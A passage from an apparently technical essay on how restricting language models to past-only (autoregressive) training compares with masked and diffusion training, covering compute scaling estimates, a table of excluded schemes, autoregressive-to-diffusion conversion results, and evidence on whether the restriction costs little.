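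Even without dropout, diffusion has an advantage only when computation is plentiful relative to the text. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that the computation diffusion needs to catch up grows as the number of unique tokens to the power 2.174, so ten times the text requires about 150 times the computation. Their formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations for 100 million tokens and 2 × 10²⁸ for a trillion, though the second figure is a very long extrapolation.

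### What the restriction rules out

A past-only rule also narrows the choice of models and training methods. It excludes some and makes others pointless, because they lose their advantage when restricted to past data.

| Scheme | What it offers | Effect of a past-only rule | Usual substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked language modelling | Context from both sides for classification and search | Excluded | Past-only training followed by masked training |
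| Prediction in random orders (XLNet) | The same, without mask symbols | Excluded, because the order is no longer that of the text | As above |
| Diffusion over a whole text | Parallel writing, filling gaps, revising | Excluded | Block diffusion, which keeps the rule between blocks |
| Latent alignment loss with teacher forcing | Tolerance of words in shifted positions | Pointless, because the trivial alignment nearly always wins | Cross entropy, or CTC on the source side |
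| Expert choice routing | Even load and variable computation per token | Excluded | Cutoffs or biases from earlier batches |
| Speech encoder that reads the whole recording | Fewer errors | Excluded | Short chunks with a limited look-ahead |
| Smoothing a series in both directions | Less noise without a lag | Excluded | Averages over past values only |

The first three schemes don't leak in their normal use. Masking and XLNet's query states keep the target out of the input, and a classifier has the whole text when it runs. A past-only rule still bars them because it excludes all later tokens, even though hiding the target would be enough. Expert choice routing does leak in a text generator, because it relies on later tokens that don't exist yet when the model is generating.

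Some substitutes recover most of what the past-only rule removes. The routing cutoffs, for example, barely changed the loss. Developers can also train a model under the rule and lift it afterwards. *Don't Retrain—Align* (Peng, Fox and colleagues, 2026) converted Qwen3, a family of autoregressive models, into diffusion models by removing the past-only mask and continuing with masked training. An added loss term kept each layer's internal states close to those of the original model. The original model received the complete text, including the hidden words, but its states were used only as training targets, so the converted model never received the hidden words as input.

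The extra term raised the share of programming problems that the 1.7-billion-parameter model solved within ten attempts from 31.1% to 40.5%. It also made training up to four times as fast. These results suggest that much of what a model learns under a past-only rule carries over to other orders, although Ettin's converted encoders show that a gap can remain.

### Does the restriction cost little?

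One could object that these comparisons exaggerate the disadvantages of past-only training. A past-only model learns from every token, whereas BERT's loss covers 15% of them and a diffusion model's covers half on average. Almost all of the most capable language models are also autoregressive, which would be surprising if the restriction were a serious handicap.

The first point is correct but explains only part of the gap. If the number of scored tokens were the main reason diffusion needs more computation, shrinking the blocks would barely have helped. With blocks of four tokens, the loss still covers only about 55% of the text, yet the multiple for a single network fell from 12.8 to 4.1. Prabhudesai and colleagues propose a second reason that fits this result better. An autoregressive model is always trained on the same order of prediction, while a diffusion model's training is spread over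 many.

Learning from every token also doesn't make up for missing context when a task needs it. The past-only encoders led only early in training, and the masked ones overtook them on most tasks as the data increased. The gap doesn't clearly disappear in larger models either. In the experiments of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, it grew from 2.1 points at 210 million parameters to 5.5 at 1 billion in classification, but narrowed from 2.9 to 1.3 in retrieval. In Ettin, the gap on MNLI was narrowest for the smallest and largest models.

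The dominance of autoregressive models is good evidence that past-only training works well for writing text, where the model has no later words to use and the restriction reduces accuracy very little. It is weaker evidence for other tasks, and even for writing it partly reflects years of investment in one method. *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, says that researchers understand how diffusion models scale far less well than how autoregressive models do. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) suggests that diffusion with random-word noise might overtake autoregressive training at larger scales, but its scaling fits use models of at most 570 million parameters.

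Search is the clearest case where the most popular models are not the kind that do best in matched comparisons. The top models on the main public leaderboard for text representations have at least seven billion parameters, and many are adapted decoders. Weller and colleagues expect a three-billion-parameter encoder to beat them, but their own matched pairs stop at one billion. Encoders much larger than that are rare, so adapted decoders remain the best available choice.
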